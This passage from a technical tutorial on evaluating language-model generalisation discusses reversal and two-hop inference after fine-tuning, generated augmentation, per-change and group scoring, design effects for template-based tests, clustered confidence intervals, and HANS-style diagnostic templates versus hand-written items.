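In the control, the model also did much worse with the data in its prompt when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. Invented words may therefore be why the prompt helped less with comparisons than with celebrities. Model size matters too, since the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some tests, including deductions, with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning. A weak model's results with the data in its prompt therefore don't show what a better reasoner could infer from the same facts.

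The above-chance scores after ordinary fine-tuning may not show that the model made the intended inference. A model that has seen "All X include Y" followed by "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" by association, although the same association gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism. With reversals, related facts in the training data can help. If the data state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model can link eagles to birds through wings without reversing the first statement. The celebrity data contain no such indirect links, and ordinary fine-tuning failed completely on them.

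For a held-out category, the training data stated only its parent category, and the test covered everything that follows from that. For example, the model might learn only that gruds are abmes and then have to infer all the properties that gruds inherit. This resembles the ordinary deduction test but removes other information about gruds that could hint at the answer. The low score after fine-tuning is hard to interpret because the prompt hardly helped.

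One possible reason is that the prompt lacked the fact. For their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt, because facts recurred and longer prompts confused the model. If they did this with the connected knowledge, a fact found in *k* documents would be missing from (7/8)^*k* of the prompts, which is 87.5% for a fact in one document and 26% for a fact in ten. The control works best when the researcher confirms that the prompt contains every fact needed for the question.

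### A score below chance

On the celebrity test, Gemini had to pick the correct name from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored about 25% before fine-tuning and almost zero afterwards. Failing to learn the reversal can't explain this drop, because a model that had learned nothing would still score about 25%.

Lampinen and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen as completions. In the training data, the celebrities used for the test appeared only with their names first, while others appeared in both orders. The model had therefore been trained to produce only the other celebrities' names after a description.

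If half of all the names had been completions and the researchers had drawn the three wrong options at random from all the names, about seven questions in eight would have included at least one wrong option that had been a completion, and the model would have chosen it. In the remaining eighth, the model would have guessed among four options, for an overall score of 1/8 × 1/4, or about 3%. The same model would have scored about 25% if none of the wrong options had been completions. The near-zero score thus reflects both a failure to reverse and a preference created by the choice of options.

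A researcher can remove a general preference for certain names by comparing each name with itself:

log *p*(name | its own description) − average of log *p*(name | other descriptions).

A positive value means that the description made its own name more likely, however rare the name was as a completion.

Another solution is to make every name a completion during training. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash by adding 120 examples that asked for a random name from the dataset. The model then had to write the name instead of choosing from options. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed completely, even with 16 attempts per question, so the preference for certain names lowered the earlier score but doesn't explain the failure to reverse.

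Showing the model the options changes the task again. Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the names without listing them in the prompt. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) listed four options from the same group of celebrities, which avoids the uneven comparison. The table gives the range of scores, in per cent, for six fine-tuned models.

| Order in training | Question asks for | No options | Four options shown |
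|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | description | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | name (reversed) | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |
| Description first | description (reversed) | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |

The models could have produced the apparent reversal in the second row by recalling facts in the trained order. Once the names are visible, a model can recall each person's description and compare it with the question. The third row supports this explanation. Models that had learned descriptions first could name the right person without seeing any options, but scored close to chance when the options were shown. When the researchers asked models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models usually started from a name, which does not help if training never went from names to descriptions.

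### Training on generated inferences

Since the model could draw these inferences from its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had it write them out as extra training text in two ways. In the first, the model rephrased and reversed one sentence at a time. Its instructions included the example of reversing "trillips are taller than zax" to "zax are shorter than trillips". In the second, the model received the whole dataset and one target document, and wrote out what followed from combining that document with the others.

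Fine-tuning on the original and generated text together raised scores on every dataset, and even on rephrasings of trained facts. Scores were about as high as with the data in the prompt on the celebrity test, and higher on several other tests.

Splitting the augmented documents into single sentences also helped. When a document states a fact twice in different words, the first version makes the second easy to predict, so the network learns little from the second. If the two versions are separate examples, the network has to learn both. Without generated text, splitting sometimes lowered the scores.

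The improvement is useful in practice, because the generated sentences add no facts from outside the dataset. But adding these sentences changes what the test measures. If they include "glon are less dangerous than femp", the test question about glon and femp no longer requires a new inference. The model already made that inference while writing the training data, with the original sentence in its prompt, and fine-tuning only had to store the result. A high score then shows that the whole procedure works, but not that fine-tuning on a statement makes its consequences available.

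A researcher can search the generated text for the test statements and report a separate score for those that don't appear in any wording. A stronger check is to train the model on a second set of facts without generating inferences from them. Chaudhry and colleagues did this with two new structures of 350 invented categories each. The model learned the facts of both, but the generated inferences covered only one. On the other structure, the augmented model did no better than one with ordinary fine-tuning, so learning the generated conclusions had not made it better at drawing its own.

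Chaudhry and colleagues also separated strict reversals, which can only be answered by reversing the trained statement, from those that could also be answered by chaining other facts. Augmentation had improved performance on strict reversals for the first structure, and they think this was most likely because the generated text contained exact copies of the test questions.

The model also improved when trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering, and this improvement did carry over to the second structure. On deductions, the model did about as well as with all the facts in its prompt. On strict reversals, it did better than the augmented model but far worse than with the facts in its prompt.

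A published example shows how the model solved the reversals. Asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, it named celebrities one at a time, recalled each one's description and rejected those that didn't fit. Like the models given four options, it repeatedly went from name to description, the order used in training, instead of reversing the fact. This method fails if the model never generates the right name or recalls a description incorrectly.

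### Other remedies for reversal

Some researchers change the training task instead of the sentences. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B to predict each complete sentence from a copy with some words hidden. Accuracy on reversed questions was 45.0% for the celebrities and 16.7% for the invented-word comparisons, compared with near zero after ordinary training.

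Accuracy fell back to zero when the first term was never hidden. This suggests that hiding words works for much the same reason as adding reversed sentences. To fill in the name in "[hidden] is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model must go from the description to the name, which is the reversed task. The network's internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained about as far apart as those of unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries.

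Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, avoided training on the reversed facts in any form. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 invented couples, using three kinds of question:

- The name of Alice's husband is? (Bob)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? (Alice)
- The name of Bob is? (Bob)

Accuracy on the test question, "The wife of Bob is?", rose from about zero to about 50%. The second question gave the model practice at answering "Alice" when asked about a wife, but it didn't mention Bob, so the model still had to connect the two. This result is better evidence of generalisation than a high score after training on generated reversals.

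However, the result was fragile. The second question can also be answered by copying the name it contains, and early in training the model did this on the test too, replying that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy also fell as the fillers got longer, from nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Testing only short names would therefore have made the problem look solved.

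Current models show a weaker version of the reversal curse on real facts, which their training text may state in both orders. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, without fine-tuning, on facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original order and 74% of reversed ones, among facts it could complete in their original context. Letting it reason first narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Rewording the questions without changing the order had no significant effect on any model.

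Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models learned the connection in both directions but have trouble retrieving it in one. That may be true, but the models could also have checked each option in the direction they were trained on, as in the celebrity experiment.

### Two-step deduction

A test of whether a model can combine two facts can look easier than it is if the training data present those facts together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about invented people. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test asked where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 such pairs of facts, the training data also included the two-step question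 and its answer, so the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243 pairs, the training data included only the separate facts.

The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they answered the new two-step questions well when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, all four models performed at chance, but they succeeded if both facts had appeared in the same training document or if one was a real fact from pretraining. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language.

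This may also help explain why ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on the syllogisms of Lampinen and colleagues, since each training example contained both premises. Putting the premises in separate documents would make the test harder.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, investigated the failure further in small Transformers trained from scratch. The training data stated each fact individually, but the two-step examples used only some of them. The models learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already served as a second step in training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

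A Transformer has to find Hay in an earlier layer before it can look up Hay's birthplace in a later one. When the model learns the birthplace as a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only pass it on, so the fact is missing from the layers that perform the second step. Accuracy improved greatly when the researchers ran the text through the same layers twice, which let the model use the lower layers again. A deduction test should therefore report separate scores for facts that were used as a second step in training and facts that weren't.

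More pretraining helps only slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models in a series, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on a simple two-step question about birth years without writing out their reasoning. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

When an inference combines a trained statement with one real fact, success depends on which fact it is. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and fine-tuned models on statements such as that the emblem of Paris shows a crab. The statements never mentioned continents. A model that used its knowledge that Paris and Munich are on the same continent would also choose the crab for Munich. Mehri and Schütze repeated this test with 70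 kinds of fact and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters.

All the models learned the trained items perfectly, but their accuracy on new ones varied widely with the kind of fact. The best predictor of this accuracy was how easily a linear classifier could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. Whether the model could state the original fact was a weaker predictor. Confirming that a model knows both facts therefore doesn't establish that it can draw new inferences from them.

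## Scoring the test and judging what it says about ordinary text

A researcher who has fine-tuned a model on the cup sentences can test it on new colours, new templates, negation or longer chains of inference. Combining the results into one score makes it hard to tell what the model has failed to learn.

### A separate score for each change

The table shows six tests for a model trained only on affirmative statements about one object at a time, with invented scores for two models.

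| What is new | Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | a red cup, after training on red boxes and blue cups | 98 | 88 |
| Filler | a violet cup | 97 | 85 |
| Template | Red is the colour of the cup. | 96 | 82 |
| Polarity | The cup is not red. Is the cup red? | 17 | 79 |
| Depth | The cup matches the box. The box is red. Is the cup red? | 95 | 74 |
| Natural text | a paragraph from a novel that mentions a red cup | 77 | 72 |
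| Average | | 80 | 80 |

Model A's one serious problem is that it usually answers "yes" when the statement contains "not". Adding negated sentences to its training data might correct this. Model B loses some accuracy with every change, so no single addition is likely to help as much.

The rows run roughly from the smallest change to the largest, but the order isn't fixed. A model may answer two-step questions correctly and still fail on negation. Each test should change only one thing.

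### What to compare the scores with

The most important comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 rules that engineers had written for industrial equipment. A typical question describes sensor readings and asks what a technician should inspect. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on questions about air-handling units, then tested it on questions about both those units and other equipment.

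| Qwen3 | Air-handling units | Other equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.5 | 66.9 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.9 | 80.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 55.3 | 64.8 |

The model improved by about the same amount on questions about the kind of equipment it had trained on and on questions about unfamiliar equipment. Its score in the second row is higher for unfamiliar equipment because those questions were easier for it from the start. The 64.8% after reinforcement learning does not show successful transfer, since it is two points lower than the score before any training.

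The researcher also needs partial-input baselines, which for the cup data means training one model on the statements alone and another on the questions alone. Each test needs its own baselines, since a clue may be stronger in some tests than in others. If a test leaves the trained statement out of the prompt, the score with the statement included is also worth reporting.

A model may not rely on a shortcut even if a baseline that uses only the shortcut scores well. De Silva and colleagues wrote a program that chose the option most similar in wording to the question. It scored 52.7%, averaged over types of equipment, which was better than five of the 29 language models. The researchers then substituted a placeholder for every word that the description of the readings shared with exactly one option. The four leading models lost only 2.1 points on average, so they depended little on matching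 words.

Researchers should also train the model several times. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) points out that networks of the same design can generalise differently because they started from different random values. In Gray's experiment with rows of cells, most of the short training runs failed, so a single run would probably have suggested that the network couldn't learn the missing case. The number of successful runs is more informative than the result of a single run or of the best run.

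### Scoring related items as a group

A group score counts a set of related items as correct only if the model answers all of them correctly. Suppose a researcher asks the six questions from the negation table about each of ten objects, making 60 items in ten groups. The following models would all score 83% on individual items.

| Model | Items correct, out of 60 | Groups correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
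| Answers "yes" only if statement and question match exactly | 50 | 0 |
| Makes no mistakes on eight objects and gets one question right on each of the others | 50 | 8 |
| Makes random mistakes on one item in six | 50 | about 3 |

The first model fails on "The cup is red. Is the cup not blue?" for every object, so it never gets a whole group right. The second seems to have learned the rule but has trouble with two of the words. The third has a (5/6)⁶ chance, or about 33%, of getting all six items right.

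A model that guessed would get every item right in only one group in 64, so a high group score is unlikely to come from luck. But the score also depends on group size. A model that is right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets every item right in 90% of groups of two but only 74% of groups of six. Researchers should therefore report group size and ordinary accuracy alongside the group score.

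De Silva and colleagues paired each question with a version that had different wording and a different order of options. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on both versions, with 59.9% on the reworded one, but it got only 48.0% of questions right in both. This means it got the original wrong for a fifth of the questions it answered correctly when reworded. From the two averages alone, rewording would have seemed to make no difference. The published figures need some caution, because two Mistral models are reported to have got more questions right in both versions than in the reworded version, which is impossible.

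### Why thousands of sentences can be little evidence

A generator can produce a thousand test sentences as easily as a hundred, but a model tends to pass or fail sentences from the same template together. If a model misreads "Red is the colour of the cup", it will probably misread "Blue is the colour of the box" too.

Let *s* be the probability of a correct answer, *m* the number of items per template, and ρ the correlation between the results on two items from the same template. If ρ is 0, the template makes no difference. If it is 1, the model gets all of a template's items right or all of them wrong. Each item contributes *s*(1 − *s*) to the variance of the number correct, and each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of items adds ρ*s*(1 − *s*). The total for one template is

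*ms*(1 − *s*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives this formula for repeated answers to one question, and the same algebra applies to items from one template. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

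With 20 templates of 50 items each and a correlation of 0.5 between items from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 1,000 items give about as much information as 39 independent ones. If the model scores 80%, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 80 ± 2.5 points, but the corrected interval is 80 ± 12.5. A second model scoring 86% would appear clearly better under the usual formula, but not after the correction.

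Weaker correlations also reduce the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of 25 prompts per family with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal size.

### More templates or more fillers

The same formula shows how best to enlarge a test. All the rows below assume a correlation of 0.5.

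| Templates | Items per template | Total items | Design effect | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 3 | 33 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 25.5 | 39 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 50.5 | 40 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 25.5 | 78 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 182 |

With 20 templates, the last column cannot exceed 20/0.5 = 40, however many fillers are used. Doubling the number of templates doubles the figure, but only if the new templates differ substantially from the old ones. More fillers still help measure accuracy on each colour.

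Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, found the same pattern in real data. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and generated 20 versions of each in 15 languages. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of one model's score in one language was 2.29 points. Going from 10 to 20 versions per template reduced it by only 3%, and unlimited further versions could reduce it by at most another 3.4%. Halving it would take about 400 templates. Ranking the models took far fewer templates. Ten gave nearly the same order as all 100, probably partly because the models varied widely in size.

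### Calculating the interval

Researchers can calculate the model's accuracy on each template and treat those figures as the data, without first estimating the correlation. If *T* is the number of templates and *d* is the standard deviation of the accuracies, the standard error of the average is *d*/√*T*.

*Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to people who mention mental health symptoms, used this method with 42 groups of reworded prompts, one group per symptom. The researchers call it conservative because they believe it assumes a correlation of 1 within each group. But if the groups are the same size, the method works for any correlation, because the group averages vary less when the correlation is low.

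In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for groups of different sizes. These add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Miller also advises reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions, and comparing two models by their differences on the same questions. Question-by-question differences also suit a comparison before and after fine-tuning. If the two sets of template scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, using these differences halves the variance of the estimated change, compared with treating the sets as independent.

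Even clustered intervals can be too narrow when there are few groups. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with known true scores and found that these intervals missed the true score too often. Only a Bayesian method that models the differences between groups was reliable at every size they tried. That method had an advantage because the simulated data followed its assumptions, but it generally did no worse than the standard intervals when they changed some of those assumptions. An interval based on 20 templates is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

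De Silva and colleagues generated 5,180 of their questions from the 118 rules, about 44 per rule, and estimated that these were worth only about 130 independent questions. That estimate seems too low, because intervals based on the rules were 3.2 times as wide as ordinary ones, which implies a design effect of about 3.2², or 10, and roughly 500 independent questions. Grouping questions by rule still changes how the leading models compare. If the top two were equally good, a gap as large as the one between them would occur by chance 15% of the time when every question is counted separately and 51% of the time when questions are grouped by rule.

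Repeating a question doesn't create a new item either. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, had 6,750 answers per model but only 225 scenarios. Because the repeated answers were almost identical, counting them separately would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Which groups to cluster by depends on the claim. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice depends on how researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment. A researcher needs to treat 20 templates as a sample when making a claim about colour statements in general, but not when measuring only how a model does on those templates. If the claim also extends to colours outside the list, the colours are a sample too. None of these confidence intervals accounts for variation between training runs.

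### HANS: a template test of models trained on ordinary sentences

Even a precise score on templates may be of little use in predicting how a model handles ordinary text. The best-known attempt to connect the two is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built to test models trained on MultiNLI, the inference dataset described earlier. They suspected that these models judged one sentence to follow from another whenever the first contained all the words of the second. That rule gives the right answer for "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer", but the wrong one for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".

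HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 items each. They cover this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, in which the second sentence is either an unbroken run of words from the first or a complete clause within it. Each shortcut gives the right answer on five of its templates and the wrong answer on the other five.

All four models scored well on the ordinary MultiNLI test, with BERT reaching 84.1%. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong one, they scored below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. Averaging the two halves would have given around 50%, which would have looked like guessing even though the models were following a consistent strategy. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS and linguists 97%, and the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves.

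The ordinary training data, MultiNLI, had encouraged the word-overlap shortcut, with 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues therefore added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the training data. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, but they might only have memorised the templates.

Holding some templates out of training gave mixed results. BERT did well on new templates with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably". But it scored 0% on passive examples where the second sentence followed from the first, probably because the only passive examples left in training were ones where it didn't. The training also improved BERT's results on a separate dataset about comparisons, greatly for short sentences and modestly for long ones.

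BERT's score on the ordinary MultiNLI test rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, even though its score on the templates improved greatly. The ordinary test contained few sentences of the kind that HANS isolates. BERT is now obsolete, but these results show why a researcher can't infer one score from the other.

### Fine-tuning on a few test examples

A model may fail a template test because it can't do the task, or because nothing in its training data resembled the test. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed separating these explanations by fine-tuning the model on a small number of examples from the difficult test and then repeating both that test and the original one. They distinguished three outcomes:

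- If the model now does well on both tests, the original training data probably lacked variety.
- If neither score changes, the model probably has a deeper weakness.
- If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one contains a shortcut.

The first outcome occurred with a test in which the second sentence of every pair ended in "and false is not true". The phrase never affects the answer, but models trained on MultiNLI tended to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Fine-tuning one model on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between the two tests. This doesn't show that the model learned how negation works, since it could have learned to ignore that phrase.

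A test of reasoning about numbers produced the third outcome. The same model closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its score on ordinary sentences fell substantially. Liu and colleagues doubted that it could have learned arithmetic so quickly and found that three simple rules scored over 80% on the test. For example, 35% of the items contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same answer. The model had probably learned patterns like this.

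*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) later found the same trade-off with questions about tables. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its scores on altered tests but lowered them on the original ones. Researchers who use this method on template data should therefore keep some templates out of the small training set. Otherwise, a high score may only mean that the model has learned the test's pattern.

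### From templates to sentences written by hand

In *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025) trained models on templates and tested them on sentences written by people. "CxG" stands for construction grammar, a theory in which sentence patterns have meanings of their own. In "She hammered the metal flat", the pattern means that the hammering made the metal flat. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same sequence of word types, but the burying didn't make the scholars alive.

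Their dataset, ConTest-NLI, covers eight such patterns with at least eight templates for each. Every generated sentence comes with one statement that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. The researchers kept the test verbs out of the training data. One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 items and found 94 labels correct, but found the items repetitive and often easy. Many statements that followed from a sentence nearly repeated it.

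The researchers measured generalisation with two existing sets of hand-written items. The first tests whether a model understands the eight patterns, and the second adds sentences with the same form but a different meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Condition | Naturalistic set | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | before fine-tuning | 57 | 33 |
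| Llama-3.1-8B | after fine-tuning | 66 | 39 |
| Mistral-8B | before fine-tuning | 49 | 36 |
| Mistral-8B | after fine-tuning | 63 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | no examples | 88 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | three examples in the prompt | 91 | 65 |

The often-quoted drop from 88% to 64% is between GPT-4o's scores on these two hand-written sets. It doesn't compare template sentences with natural ones, and GPT-4o wasn't fine-tuned. The size of the drop is uncertain because GPT-4o scored 58% on the adversarial set in an earlier study. People scored 90% and 83% on the two sets.

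Fine-tuning on templates raised the two small models' scores on the first hand-written set by 9 and 14 points. Some of this gain could come from practice with the three possible answers. Training on unrelated inference examples would have shown whether it did. The gains were much smaller on the adversarial set, where guessing would score 33%.

Mackintosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface cues and don't acquire meanings that transfer. The low adversarial scores support the claim about surface cues for these models. But the eight training patterns included the one in "hammered the metal flat" but not the one in "buried scholars alive". A model could therefore fit that part of the training data by assuming that a final adjective always describes a result. Training on both patterns would test whether the models can learn the difference.

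### Two kinds of score on the same models

More recent studies compare generated and human-written items directly, using models without special fine-tuning. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested dozens of open-weight models on the original mathematics problems and on versions generated from them. Accuracy on the generated versions was 3.1 points lower on average, and the difference was about the same for strong and weak models. In English, the difference was 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.0, so there may have been no real difference.

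Scores on these templates therefore predict scores on the original problems quite well. But each template keeps the story and reasoning of a human-written problem and changes only the names, numbers and some details. A template like "The [object] is [colour]" is much less like what people normally write. The original problems are also widely available online, so the models may have seen them in training, which would raise scores on the originals even if the templates were no harder.

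De Silva and colleagues rewrote the formal conditions in their questions as equivalent ordinary prose. Accuracy fell for all 17 models they tested, by 1.8 to 9.6 points and by 4.2 on average. A score on the formal version therefore slightly overestimates how well a model handles ordinary descriptions.

Changing the conditions themselves had a much larger effect. When the researchers reversed the comparisons, so that "above 80 degrees" became "below 80 degrees", and added the option "None of the above", Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original action 63% of the time. They conclude that models recognise the form of a rule instead of evaluating its conditions. That may be partly right, although some inspections make sense whether a reading is too high or too low. The researchers checked the altered questions by hand, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

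Evidence on text generated by language models, which varies more than template text, is also mixed. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library cataloguing tasks, cites one study in which generated reading tests were valid but easier than the human-written originals. Another found that generated tests based on real documents could rank models in the same order as human-made tests. A generated test can therefore help choose between models even if its scores are too high.

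### Diagnosis and proof of ability

The argument for diagnostic templates is that they can reveal a specific mistake that an ordinary test contains too few examples to show. HANS revealed such a mistake in models that scored up to 84% on ordinary sentences.

A high score may not prove ability, because researchers can only rule out the shortcuts they have thought of. The templates also reflect the researcher's own idea of the task. If no template mentions a change of colour, a model may answer every question about cups correctly and still misunderstand "The cup was red before she painted it".

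A low score also doesn't establish why the model got these sentences wrong. The cause may be an odd phrase or an unfamiliar answer format, as the recovery after 100 examples suggests. The evidence for a broader weakness is stronger if the model makes the same mistake in several different templates and people find the items easy.

To find out whether training on templates has improved a model's handling of ordinary text, the researcher has to test the model on such text before and after fine-tuning. A general reading test is unlikely to be sensitive enough, as BERT's gain of 0.3 points on MultiNLI shows. A better test for the cup data would use passages from novels, product descriptions and conversations in which the answer depends on the colour of a particular object. People would have to label the passages, and the statistical analysis should treat those from the same document as one group.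 Some passages should mention two colours or say that a colour has changed, so that the model can't find the answer just by looking for a colour word.
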